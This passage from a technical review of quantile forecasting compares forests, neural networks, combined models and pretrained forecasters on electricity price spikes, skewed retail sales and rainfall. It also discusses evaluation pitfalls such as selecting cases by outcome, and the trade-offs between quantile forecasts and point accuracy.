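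| Linear quantile regression | 6.89 | 82.3% | 36.8 | 67.6 | 72% | 8% |
| Forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 | 70% | 71% |
| Recurrent network | 5.59 | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 87% | 12% |

The network's CRPS was 4.4% lower than the forest's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The network's intervals were 11% narrower, and its coverage was closer to 90% than the forest's. It was also closer than the 89.3% coverage of the standard benchmark that Agrawal and O'Sullivan describe in their text as the closest to nominal. The forest had the better interval score. Someone choosing between the two on these averages would probably pick the network or consider them tied.

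### The 52 hours above £200

The price exceeded £200 in 52 hours of 2025. The forest's intervals contained 37 of these prices and the network's contained 6.

These hours make up only 0.6% of the year, so a model that missed all of them would lose 0.6 percentage points of average coverage. Prices should exceed a correct 0.95 quantile in 5% of all hours, or about 438 hours a year, so a model could miss all 52 spikes and still have the right share of prices above that quantile. For the network, 4.7% of prices lay above the upper end of its intervals, close to the intended 5%.

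The models differed only on the highest prices. Another 71 prices were between £150 and £200, and the published percentages imply that both models covered about 80% of them.

### Why the forest covered more spikes

Agrawal and O'Sullivan's explanation is that the forest's stored prices include earlier spikes. The network learns a smooth function from data with very few spikes, so its upper quantile moves towards ordinary prices where examples are rare.

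Storing spikes can't be the whole explanation, because the simplest method in the table also stores a year of prices and covered none of the 52 hours. A forest's 0.95 quantile exceeds £200 only if more than 5% of its weight falls on past hours with prices above £200. At the start of 2025, only 30 of roughly 8,700 training hours (0.3%) had such prices. The forest therefore had to give these hours about 15 times the average weight, which it can do only if its splits separate the conditions in which spikes occur. Good inputs were not enough either, since the linear regression had nearly the same inputs and covered 8% of the 52 hours.

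The pinball losses at each level fit this explanation.

| Quantile level | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 1.17 | 1.94 | 3.71 | 4.19 | 2.97 | 1.95 | 1.22 |
| Network | 1.17 | 1.91 | 3.48 | 3.94 | 2.91 | 2.05 | 1.39 |

The network had lower loss at quantile levels from 0.10 to 0.80, while the forest's loss was 5% lower at 0.90 and 12% lower at 0.95. Since the interval score is 20 times the sum of the losses at the two ends of the interval, the forest's whole lead in that score comes from the upper end. The 52 spike hours could account for all of that lead if, on average, the network's upper end was about £30 further below the price than the forest's in those hours. The losses are averages over the whole year, so they do not show how much of the lead comes from spikes.

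Agrawal and O'Sullivan also removed groups of inputs and refitted the models. The table shows how much the average pinball loss rose.

| Inputs removed | Forest | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Wind forecasts | 38.1% | 18.7% |
| Demand forecast | 19.4% | 5.2% |
| Gas price | 1.9% | 20.0% |
| Past auction prices | 6.2% | 6.3% |

They suggest that the forest finds spikes by matching hours when supply is tight, whereas the network follows the cost of generation. The experiment is weak evidence for this because it measures the loss over all hours, most of them ordinary. The models also had different training data. The network's two years included much of 2023, when the average price was £94, against £72 in 2024, so it may have needed the gas price to distinguish the two periods. A more direct test would train both models on the same period and measure how each input affects coverage in the spike hours.

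The training procedure may also have contributed. Each network stopped training when its loss on the last 14 days of the window stopped improving. Most 14-day periods contain few or no hours above £200, so ordinary days usually determined when the 0.95 network stopped training.

### Negative prices reverse the ranking

Prices fell below zero in 149 hours of 2025, when wind and solar power were plentiful and demand was low. The network covered 87% of these prices and the forest 70%. Storing past extremes was not enough for the forest to do well here, even though 2024 had 139 negative hours and only 30 above £200. The larger number of examples may have helped the network more, because it has to learn a smooth function from its examples.

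Part of the forest's shortfall may be consistent with good calibration. In the 2023 and 2024 data, prices were negative only when demand minus wind and solar power was below 5 gigawatts, and they were negative in 10.1% of those hours. A calibrated forecast that used only this threshold would put its 0.05 quantile near the median of the negative prices, so it would cover only about half of them.

Misses at the lower end of an interval also add less to the loss. The lowest price of 2025 was −£29, whereas a spike can exceed the upper end by hundreds of pounds. This may be why the two models had the same loss at level 0.05 despite their different coverage of negative prices.

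### Correcting the network or combining it with the forest

Agrawal and O'Sullivan tried two remedies for the missed spikes. The first was conformal correction, which moves the ends of the intervals according to past misses. They applied it only to the network, once with fixed corrections from the second half of 2024 and once with corrections updated daily from the latest 60 days. The second remedy was quantile regression averaging. At each level $\tau$, it forecasts a weighted sum of the models' quantiles:

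$$\hat q_\tau=\sum_m \beta_{m,\tau}\,\hat q_{m,\tau}$$

The weights $\beta_{m,\tau}$ minimise the pinball loss at level $\tau$ on earlier forecasts that the models made without seeing the outcomes.

| 90% interval | Coverage | Width | Interval score | Coverage above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 12% |
| Network, fixed correction | 91.2% | 34.3 | 51.3 | 12% |
| Network, daily correction | 90.0% | 34.1 | 51.7 | 19% |
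| Network and forest combined | 89.3% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% |

The correction hardly helped because it adds the same amount to the upper end in every hour, and the upper end was already high enough on average. The fixed correction lowered the upper end slightly, so the share of prices above it rose from 4.7% to 4.9%, and most of the extra width went to the lower end. With daily updates, the intervals contained four more spikes, probably because the correction grew after a run of high prices. At the 80% level, where the network covered too little (77.8%), the daily correction raised coverage to 80.1%, but the interval score did not improve there either.

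Combining the models changes the upper end of the interval by different amounts in different hours. With weights of 0.6 for the forest and 0.4 for the network, upper ends of £260 and £170 would combine to £224, which covers a price of £210. In an ordinary hour, when both upper ends are near £100, the combined one is too, so the interval gets no wider. The fitted weights followed the models' strengths, with the forest typically having the larger weight at quantile levels up to 0.20 and from 0.90, and the network from 0.30 to 0.80.

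The combined forecast had a CRPS of 5.23, significantly lower than either model's. It covered 34 of the 52 spikes, three fewer than the forest alone, but its intervals were 10% narrower. Adding the standard benchmark as a third model lowered the CRPS to 5.14 and left spike coverage unchanged.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had already combined such models to forecast electricity demand in *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts*. They used five small neural networks, four forests and four boosted-tree models, with non-negative weights that added up to one at each quantile level. The combination's pinball loss was on average 4.39% lower than that of the best single model. The forests may have performed worse than they could have, because the paper describes taking quantiles of the individual trees' predictions. Those predictions are averages, so their spread reflects differences between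 the trees and leaves out most of the variation in demand itself.

### Price spikes in South Australia

In *A probabilistic forecast methodology for volatile electricity prices*, Cornell, Dinh and Pourmousavi (2023) studied a market with much larger spikes. In South Australia, the yearly median price ranged from 39 to 84 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour between 2018 and 2021, but the legal maximum in 2021 was 15,100. They forecast prices for every five minutes of the next day and refitted the models daily. The table gives the pinball loss for a linear quantile regression, a forest trained on one year of data, and a combination of these two with two forests trained on shorter periods and a point-forecast model.

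| Quantile level | Linear | Forest | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.36 | 11.63 | 11.14 |
| 0.50 | 20.99 | 21.18 | 20.42 |
| 0.90 | 17.11 | 16.88 | 16.49 |
| 0.95 | 14.85 | 14.49 | 14.25 |
| 0.975 | 12.98 | 12.67 | 12.48 |

The linear model had the better average score (CRPS of 38.14 against 38.51), but the forest was 1% to 2% better at the three highest quantile levels. The combination beat each individual model at every level. A version that combined only the models' central forecasts was worse than the best individual model at the 0.95 level (14.63 against 14.49), so the combination needed the models' own upper quantiles to beat the individual models there.

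Cornell and colleagues removed the most extreme spikes from the training data and replaced each with the latest ordinary price. This made most models more accurate between quantile levels 0.10 and 0.95, but they recommend keeping the spikes for more extreme levels. The experiment does not test whether forests do well because they store spikes, and the study includes no neural network. Although the forest led at high levels, the forests' intervals contained too few prices. The one-year forest's 95% intervals contained 89.5% of prices, and the combination's contained 90.8%.

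A few extreme prices also have a large effect on these losses. If the price reaches 15,000 dollars and the 0.975 forecast is 300, the loss is about 14,300. One hundred such five-minute periods, about eight hours in four years, would add 3.4 to the average loss at that level. No model in the study could have forecast these prices at 0.975 without being far too high the rest of the time. They therefore add nearly the same amount to every model's score, which makes the models look more alike.

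The length of the training period matters too. A forest trained on only one month of data was worse on average, but it was better at the median in early 2020, when the pandemic changed the market. In the British study, a spike drops out of the forest's training data after 364 days, so a calm year would leave the forest with few or no spikes to learn from.

### The danger of selecting cases by outcome

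Coverage above £200 counts only hours in which the price turned out to be high. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) showed that this kind of selection rewards exaggeration. In its simulation, each outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3, and $\mu$ itself comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/3. One forecaster knows $\mu$ and reports the correct distribution. Another, the "extremist", adds 2.5 to every forecast. The coverage figures in the table follow from these distributions.

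| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% | Coverage of 90% interval, all cases | Coverage, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.46 | 0.96 | 90% | 48% |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 8% | 65% |

The extremist is useless in general but looks better than the correct forecaster in the highest 5% of cases. The correct forecaster covers only 48% of these cases because very high outcomes are mostly ones that chance pushed above their expected value. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes the same effect in supermarket sales. Every product that sold no units on a given day had a forecast above zero, so all these forecasts look too high even if they were right on average.

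Agrawal and O'Sullivan fixed their thresholds before looking at the test data, so they could not choose one that suited the result. But they still selected the hours by outcome, so a perfect forecast would also have covered fewer than 90% of the 52 spikes, and nobody knows how many fewer. The forest's advantage is still real, because it also had a lower pinball loss at levels 0.90 and 0.95 over all hours, and a method that always predicted extreme values would have done badly on that measure.

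Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast instead. For example, one could take all hours in which a model's 0.95 quantile exceeded £200 and check whether the price was above that quantile in about 5% of them. Another remedy is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the distribution above a threshold $r$:

$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_r^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}(z\ge y)\big)^2\,dz$$

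Every case gets a score, including those with low outcomes, so a forecaster who exaggerates is penalized on ordinary days. In the simulation, with the threshold at the start of the highest 5%, the correct forecaster scores 0.018 and the extremist 0.575. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) and *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) use this score to compare AI weather models with physical simulations. The score can mislead if the threshold is so high that no outcome exceeds it, because it then equals the integral of $(1-F(z))^2$ above the threshold, which is smallest for the forecast that gives extremes the least probability. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at detecting the better forecast.

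Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, propose two checks. The number of outcomes above a high threshold should match the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it, and the sizes of the excesses should match the forecast distribution above the threshold. A forecast can pass either check and fail the other. The British forecasts would not allow the second check in full, because their highest quantile level is 0.95. If that quantile is £180, the forecast gives a 5% chance of a higher price but does not show whether that price is more likely to be near £190 or £600.

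### How much the 52 hours prove

High prices come in episodes, so the 52 hours are not independent. The week from 2 to 8 January 2025 alone had 13 hours above £150, of which the forest covered 11 and the network 4. If the hours were independent, the standard errors of the two coverage figures would be about 6 and 4 percentage points. Even if the 52 hours amounted to only ten independent episodes, the gap of 59 points would be more than three standard errors. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in 2025, but the data come from one market in one year, and the next spikes may have other causes.

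The result also may not apply to DeepTCN. Training on many related series gives a network more examples of extremes than training on a single price series, and the British network was not convolutional. By contrast, the convolutional network in the Dutch wind study by Veldkamp and colleagues forecast the strongest winds better than the forest did, possibly because its map of the wind field contained more information about when strong winds would occur.

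## What do quantile forecasts cost in point accuracy?

Most people who use quantile forecasts also want one central number, for a budget or a flour order. That number can get worse for three reasons. The median may be the wrong central number for the purpose. Training a network on several quantile levels at once may make its median less accurate. A model that assumes no particular distribution may use the data less efficiently than one that assumes, for example, a normal distribution.

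### The median and the mean of a skewed outcome

A network with quantile outputs normally reports its 0.5 quantile, the median, as its point forecast. The median equals the mean in a symmetric distribution, but sales, rainfall and prices often have a long upper tail that pulls the mean above the median. For example, if the logarithm of an outcome is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the outcome has a median of 1 and a mean of $e^{1/2}$, or about 1.65. The table gives the expected errors of three forecasters who know this distribution exactly.

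| Forecast | Value | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.00 | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| Average of the nine deciles | 1.33 | 2.18 | 1.16 |
| Mean | 1.65 | 2.16 | 1.26 |

Forecasting the median raises the root mean squared error by about 4%, and forecasting the mean raises the mean absolute error by about 12%. The first penalty is small because the expected squared error of a forecast $c$ is

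$$E\big[(Y-c)^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}(Y)+\big(E[Y]-c\big)^2$$

Here the variance is 4.67 and the squared gap between mean and median is only 0.42. The mean and median of any distribution are at most one standard deviation apart, so forecasting the median instead of the mean can raise RMSE by at most about 41%.

The bias is much larger, with the median 39% below the mean. A company that added up the medians for 1,000 such products would forecast sales of 1,000 units but could expect to sell 1,649.

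Nie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Ranking*, measured both effects on daily sales of 31,213 retail products. They trained boosted trees (XGBoost) and a Temporal Fusion Transformer on squared error, on absolute error, and on the pinball loss at level 0.6. The table shows total absolute error as a share of total demand. The last column covers volatile products, whose standard deviation is at least 1.5 times their mean.

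| Model and training loss | Error | Bias, all products | Bias, volatile products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, squared | 46.8% | +3.5% | +26% |
| Boosted trees, absolute | 42.7% | −8.8% | −69% |
| Boosted trees, pinball at 0.6 | 45.3% | +4.5% | −42% |
| Transformer, squared | 49.3% | −0.4% | −33% |
| Transformer, absolute | 47.8% | −7.6% | −89% |
| Transformer, pinball at 0.6 | 48.5% | +5.0% | −73% |

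Training on absolute error raised the boosted trees' mean squared error by only 1% (from 11.91 to 12.06) and lowered the transformer's by 3%. As in the lognormal example, forecasting the median has little effect on squared error but adds a lot of bias, most of all for the products with the most irregular sales.

Forecasting a slightly higher quantile does not solve the problem, because the mean's quantile level depends on the shape of the distribution. For a lognormal outcome with log standard deviation $\sigma$, that level is $\Phi(\sigma/2)$, which is 0.60 for $\sigma=0.5$, 0.69 for $\sigma=1$ and 0.84 for $\sigma=2$. This may be why the 0.6-quantile forecasts of Nie and colleagues were too high overall but far too low for volatile products.

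### Recovering a mean from quantiles

The mean is the average of the quantiles over all levels:

$$E[Y\mid x]=\int_0^1 Q_\tau(x)\,d\tau$$

The formula holds because picking a level at random between 0 and 1 and taking its quantile gives a random draw from the distribution. With nine deciles, the simplest approximation to the mean is their plain average. In the lognormal example, this average is 1.33, about halfway from the median to the mean, and its root mean squared error is only 1% above the minimum.

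The missing half lies in the upper tail. Outcomes above the 0.9 quantile average 6.4, but the highest of the nine deciles is 3.6. Averaging 99 quantiles instead of nine raises the estimate to 1.57. The deciles don't measure the length of the tail, yet the mean rises by 0.1 for every unit added to the average outcome above the 0.9 quantile. A user who needs an exact mean has to assume a shape for the tail or train an extra output on squared error.

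Users of current pretrained forecasters have to handle this problem themselves. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), for example, Google's TimesFM-3 outputs only the nine deciles, and its point forecast is the median.

The average of the deciles is most useful for products that sell rarely. Suppose one product sells 5 units on 45% of days and nothing on the others, and another sells 5 units on 5% of days. Both have a median of 0. The average of the deciles is 2.2 for the first product, close to its true mean of 2.25, and 0 for the second, whose true mean is 0.25. *When, Not How Much* (2026) compared the median with the average of the quantiles for sparse events, using seven pretrained models that report medians. It used a measure based on average precision to assess how well the forecasts rank cases with an event above cases without one. The average of the quantiles was significantly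 better for all seven models on the Favorita grocery data and for four on the Amazon data. The typical gains were small, at 0.012 and 0.003 respectively.

### One network per level or one for all

A multi-quantile network uses mostly the same weights for every level, so training it on the 0.9 quantile could in principle make its median forecasts less accurate. *OrderFusion* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on prices in the German and Austrian intraday electricity markets, where companies trade until shortly before delivery. Its network forecasts seven quantile levels between 0.10 and 0.90. The paper compared seven separate networks, one network with seven ordinary outputs, and two ways to prevent quantile crossing. The results are averages over both markets, three price indices, three test periods and five random starts.

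| Design | Pinball loss | Crossing rate | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network per level | 4.73 | 2.07% | 11.31 | 28.39 |
| One network for all levels | 4.72 | 1.97% | 11.30 | 28.44 |
| One network per level, sorted | 4.73 | 0% | 11.31 | 28.38 |
| One network, steps outwards from the median | 4.72 | 0% | 11.29 | 28.40 |

The differences in accuracy are at most 0.2%. Sharing weights across quantile levels also did little to prevent crossing. A conflict between levels should be easiest to see in a network with little spare capacity, and this one has only 4,872 weights. However, three of the seven levels are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, which place almost the same demands on the shared weights. A network trained on 0.5 and 0.99 might behave differently.

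Adding more quantile levels does not seem to reduce point accuracy either. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, pretrained the same transformer with 9, 21 and 99 quantile outputs and tested the medians on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. The mean absolute scaled errors were 0.699, 0.700 and 0.696. The CRPS, computed on the same nine levels for all three versions, was 0.482, 0.481 and 0.480. Each version was trained only once, so these differences are probably noise. The experiment did not include a version trained on the median alone.

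### The same network trained on different losses

van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, found that extra quantiles can even improve the central forecast. They trained an existing network for short-term rain forecasts on radar maps of the Netherlands. It reads 90 minutes of maps and predicts the next hour. One version trained on squared error, one on absolute error, and one on the pinball loss at levels 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. Only the loss and the number of outputs changed.

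| Training loss | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.0151 | 0.0424 |
| Absolute error | 0.0161 | 0.0348 |
| Pinball loss, median output | 0.0138 | 0.0345 |

The first two rows follow the lognormal example. Each network was better on the measure it was trained on, and the one trained on squared error had a 22% higher absolute error than the other. The median forecast of the quantile network beat both of them, and its squared error was 8.6% lower than that of the network trained on squared error.

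A perfect median forecast cannot have a smaller expected squared error than a perfect mean forecast, so the gain must come from better learning from limited data, here 5,734 training samples. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon suggest that the upper quantiles give the shared layers an extra training signal. The comparison with the second row supports this, since training on absolute error targets the same median without the upper quantiles.

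The size of the gain is uncertain. Each version was trained five times, but only the run with the lowest validation loss was tested. The weights of the upper quantiles were also chosen to minimise the squared error of the median on validation data, and the other two versions had no such tuning. The 0.8% lead in absolute error is too small to mean much.

The loss can affect accuracy even when the mean and the median coincide. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the squared loss gives large errors disproportionate weight, while the pinball loss grows only in proportion to the error. For $n$ independent outcomes with variance $\sigma^2$ and density $f(m)$ at the median, the large-sample variances of the two estimates of the centre are

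$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{sample mean})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{sample median})\approx\frac{1}{4\,n\,f(m)^2}$$

If the outcomes are normal, the sample median has a 57% higher variance than the sample mean. If they follow a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has many more extreme values, the median's variance is 38% lower. Training on the pinball loss can therefore reduce point accuracy on series with few outliers and improve it on series with frequent outliers.

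### Pretrained forecasters with quantile outputs

Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026), in *Toto 2.0*, describe quantile outputs as standard among the leading large pretrained forecasters. The first version of Toto, from the monitoring company Datadog, output a mixture of Student's t-distributions. This became numerically unstable as the models grew, and training diverged when predictions approached zero. The new version outputs nine deciles instead.

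The change also affected the optimiser, the procedure that turns errors into weight updates. If a median forecast is 100 loaves, the gradient of the pinball loss is −0.5 whether demand is 101 or 200, while the gradient of the squared error is −2 in the first case and −200 in the second. The pinball gradient therefore gives the direction of an error but not its size, so the optimiser has to find a suitable step size by other means. Khwaja and colleagues argue that the usual optimiser, AdamW, works less well with such gradients, and they replaced it for most of the weights.

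Wen, Gifford and colleagues report results for several of these models on TIME, a benchmark of 98 tasks from 50 data sets that earlier benchmarks had rarely used. The point forecasts are medians, and both scores are relative to those of a forecast that repeats the last season.

| Model | Output | Scaled absolute error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | Quantiles | 0.660 | 0.549 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (Google) | Quantiles | 0.667 | 0.559 |
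| TiRex | Quantiles | 0.681 | 0.565 |
| Toto, first version | Assumed distribution | 0.696 | 0.576 |

The models with better medians also had better distributions, so there is no sign of a trade-off. Khwaja and colleagues report that the largest Toto 2.0 model had a CRPS of 0.532 and beat Chronos-2 on every measure they used. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the output type, because the models also differ in size, training data and architecture. Both scores also reward accurate medians. A benchmark that included squared error or total bias might rank the models differently, especially on skewed series.

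### Assumed distributions against quantiles

Assuming a distribution of the right shape gives more precise quantile estimates than taking quantiles directly from the sample. Suppose we estimate the 0.9 quantile from $n$ normally distributed outcomes. Estimating the mean and standard deviation and calculating $\hat\mu+1.28\hat\sigma$ gives a variance of about $1.82\,\sigma^2/n$. Taking the 0.9 quantile of the sample gives $2.92\,\sigma^2/n$, which is 60% more. At level 0.99, the sample quantile has almost four times the variance of the estimate that assumes normality. If the assumed shape is wrong, this advantage disappears with enough data, because more data do not remove the error caused by the wrong shape.

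Assuming a distribution can also harm the point forecast. In the normal negative log-likelihood, the gradient for the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$, so a case with three times the standard deviation gets one-ninth the weight. This weighting is efficient if the estimated standard deviations are accurate, but early in training the network can reduce a hard case's weight by raising $\sigma$ and then stop improving its mean.

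The experimental results are mixed. The quantile version of DeepTCN always beat its Gaussian one, while Tomar and colleagues found the reverse on two of three data sets. Hasson, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, compared DeepAR, which assumes a distribution, with CNN-QR, a convolutional version of Amazon's 2017 quantile network. The pinball loss at the median measures point accuracy here.

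| Data | DeepAR, median | CNN-QR, median |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.0929 | 0.0918 |
| Car parts | 1.0135 | 1.0048 |
| Daily series from the M4 competition | 0.0354 | 0.0209 |
| Traffic | 0.1307 | 0.1578 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.3062 | 0.3048 |
| Bike rentals in Washington | 0.4318 | 0.4422 |

The quantile network had the lower loss on four of the six data sets, but only by about 1% on three of them. The largest differences do not all favor the same network. The networks differ in architecture as well as output, so these results give no general reason to prefer either kind of output for point accuracy.

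### Why a forest keeps its mean

A quantile regression forest gives the same mean forecast as an ordinary random forest, because it grows the same trees and differs only in keeping the individual outcomes in each leaf instead of just their average. In the cake example, the same weights give a mean of 16.1 and a median of 12, and the baker can use either. She does not have to reconstruct the mean from a few deciles, because the weighted average of past sales includes the upper tail up to the largest past sale.

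Tuning for quantile forecasts can indirectly reduce point accuracy. Berkowitz and colleagues found that the settings that minimise the squared error of the mean often give poor outer quantiles, so one forest may not be the best choice for both purposes. Growing two forests, one tuned for each purpose, avoids the compromise.

With separate trees for each quantile level, the trees for the 0.95 quantile could split on an input that changes only the spread, and each level could have its own leaf size. But the quantiles could then cross, and the mean would need another forest. The splits would also be noisier at extreme levels. In a node of 20 cases, the 0.95 quantile is the second-largest outcome, so one unusual day can determine where the tree splits.

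Evidence from boosted trees suggests that this noise matters. Hofmeyr (2022), in *Getting more from your regression model*, compared boosted trees fitted separately to each quantile level with quantiles derived from a single boosted model of the mean. On 50 data sets, the single model had the lower pinball loss in 98% of comparisons at levels 0.005 and 0.995, and in 64% at levels 0.25 and 0.75. Better tuning would probably narrow the gap, because Hofmeyr tuned only the number of trees and kept their depth at six, and trees that deep may be too flexible for extreme levels.

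### The Level Set Forecaster

Hasson and colleagues introduced a method that leaves any existing point forecast unchanged and adds a distribution to it. The Level Set Forecaster groups past cases for which the model made similar forecasts and uses their actual outcomes as the forecast distribution. It works as follows:

1. Train a point forecaster and calculate its forecasts for all training cases.
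2. Sort the cases by forecast and fill groups from the lowest forecast upwards, starting a new group whenever the current one has reached a minimum size. If the last group is too small, merge it with the one before.
3. For a new case, find the past forecast closest to the new one and read the quantiles off the outcomes in its group.

Suppose a baker has nine past days and a minimum group size of three.

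| Group | Forecasts | Actual demand |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 82, 85, 88 | 79, 91, 84 |
| Middle | 97, 101, 104 | 90, 108, 99 |
| High | 118, 123, 127 | 131, 104, 140 |

If the model forecasts 103 loaves for tomorrow, the closest past forecast is 104, so the distribution consists of 90, 99 and 108. The median is 99, and the point forecast stays at 103. Hasson and colleagues used groups of at least 100 cases in most of their experiments. If the point forecaster is a single decision tree and the minimum group size is one, the method becomes a quantile regression forest with one tree.

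The proof of consistency requires that cases with similar means also have similar distributions. This is often roughly true of sales, which tend to vary more at higher levels. It fails if a dry Tuesday and a wet Saturday both have a mean of 100 loaves but demand varies much more on the Saturday. The Level Set Forecaster always puts these two days in the same group, so its intervals are too wide for the Tuesday and too narrow for the Saturday. A forest can separate them, depending on its splits.

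Hasson and colleagues applied the method to XGBoost and compared it with other forecasters on the same six collections of series. The table gives the average pinball loss at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, doubled and divided by total demand.

| Data | Level Set Forecaster | Quantile forest | Boosted trees per level | DeepAR | CNN-QR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.050 | 0.079 | 0.148 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
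| Car parts | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.758 | 0.988 | 0.757 |
| M4 daily | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Traffic | 0.121 | 0.129 | 0.106 | 0.091 | 0.113 |
| Wikipedia | 0.293 | 0.307 | 0.253 | 0.242 | 0.248 |
| Bike rentals | 0.338 | 0.393 | 0.317 | 0.284 | 0.282 |

The Level Set Forecaster was the best method on electricity and, by a small margin, on the M4 series. It beat the forest on five of the six data sets, but the forest had only ten trees with leaves of one case. The forest was also trained on 10,000 windows instead of up to a million because its training was slow. The networks were clearly better on traffic, Wikipedia and bike rentals.

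The method also did well with a stronger point forecaster. The M5 competition, on retail sales, had separate contests for point and probabilistic forecasts. Hasson and colleagues took the winning point forecast, which combines 220 boosted-tree models, and used their method to add distributions. On individual products, its average loss was 0.356, which would have ranked fourth when compared with the top five probabilistic entries, whose losses ranged from 0.336 to 0.361. At the 0.995 quantile, however, its loss was 0.086, worse than all five (0.055 to 0.077). Each group in this test had at least 200 cases, and in a group of 200 the 0.995 quantile is the second-largest outcome.

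On ten smaller data sets without a time order, the 90% intervals covered between 76% and 95% of outcomes. The three lowest figures, 76% to 79%, may come from overfitting. A model that has partly memorised the training outcomes makes training forecasts that are too close to them, so outcomes within each group vary less than they do for new cases. Hofmeyr warns about this in his own version of the method, which weights past cases by how close their forecasts are to the new one instead of grouping them. He discards any model whose training error is less than half its validation error, and for forests he uses out-of-bag forecasts.

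Hofmeyr's version, applied to an ordinary random forest, had a lower pinball loss than a quantile regression forest in 74% to 82% of comparisons on his 50 data sets, depending on the quantile level. He tuned only the number of inputs tried at each split, so more tuning might have improved the quantile forests. In a simulation where cases with the same mean had very different spreads, his method's loss was up to 31% higher than the quantile forest's. The method's intervals were far too narrow where data were sparse and the spread was large, and he advises caution in applications where rare extremes matter most.
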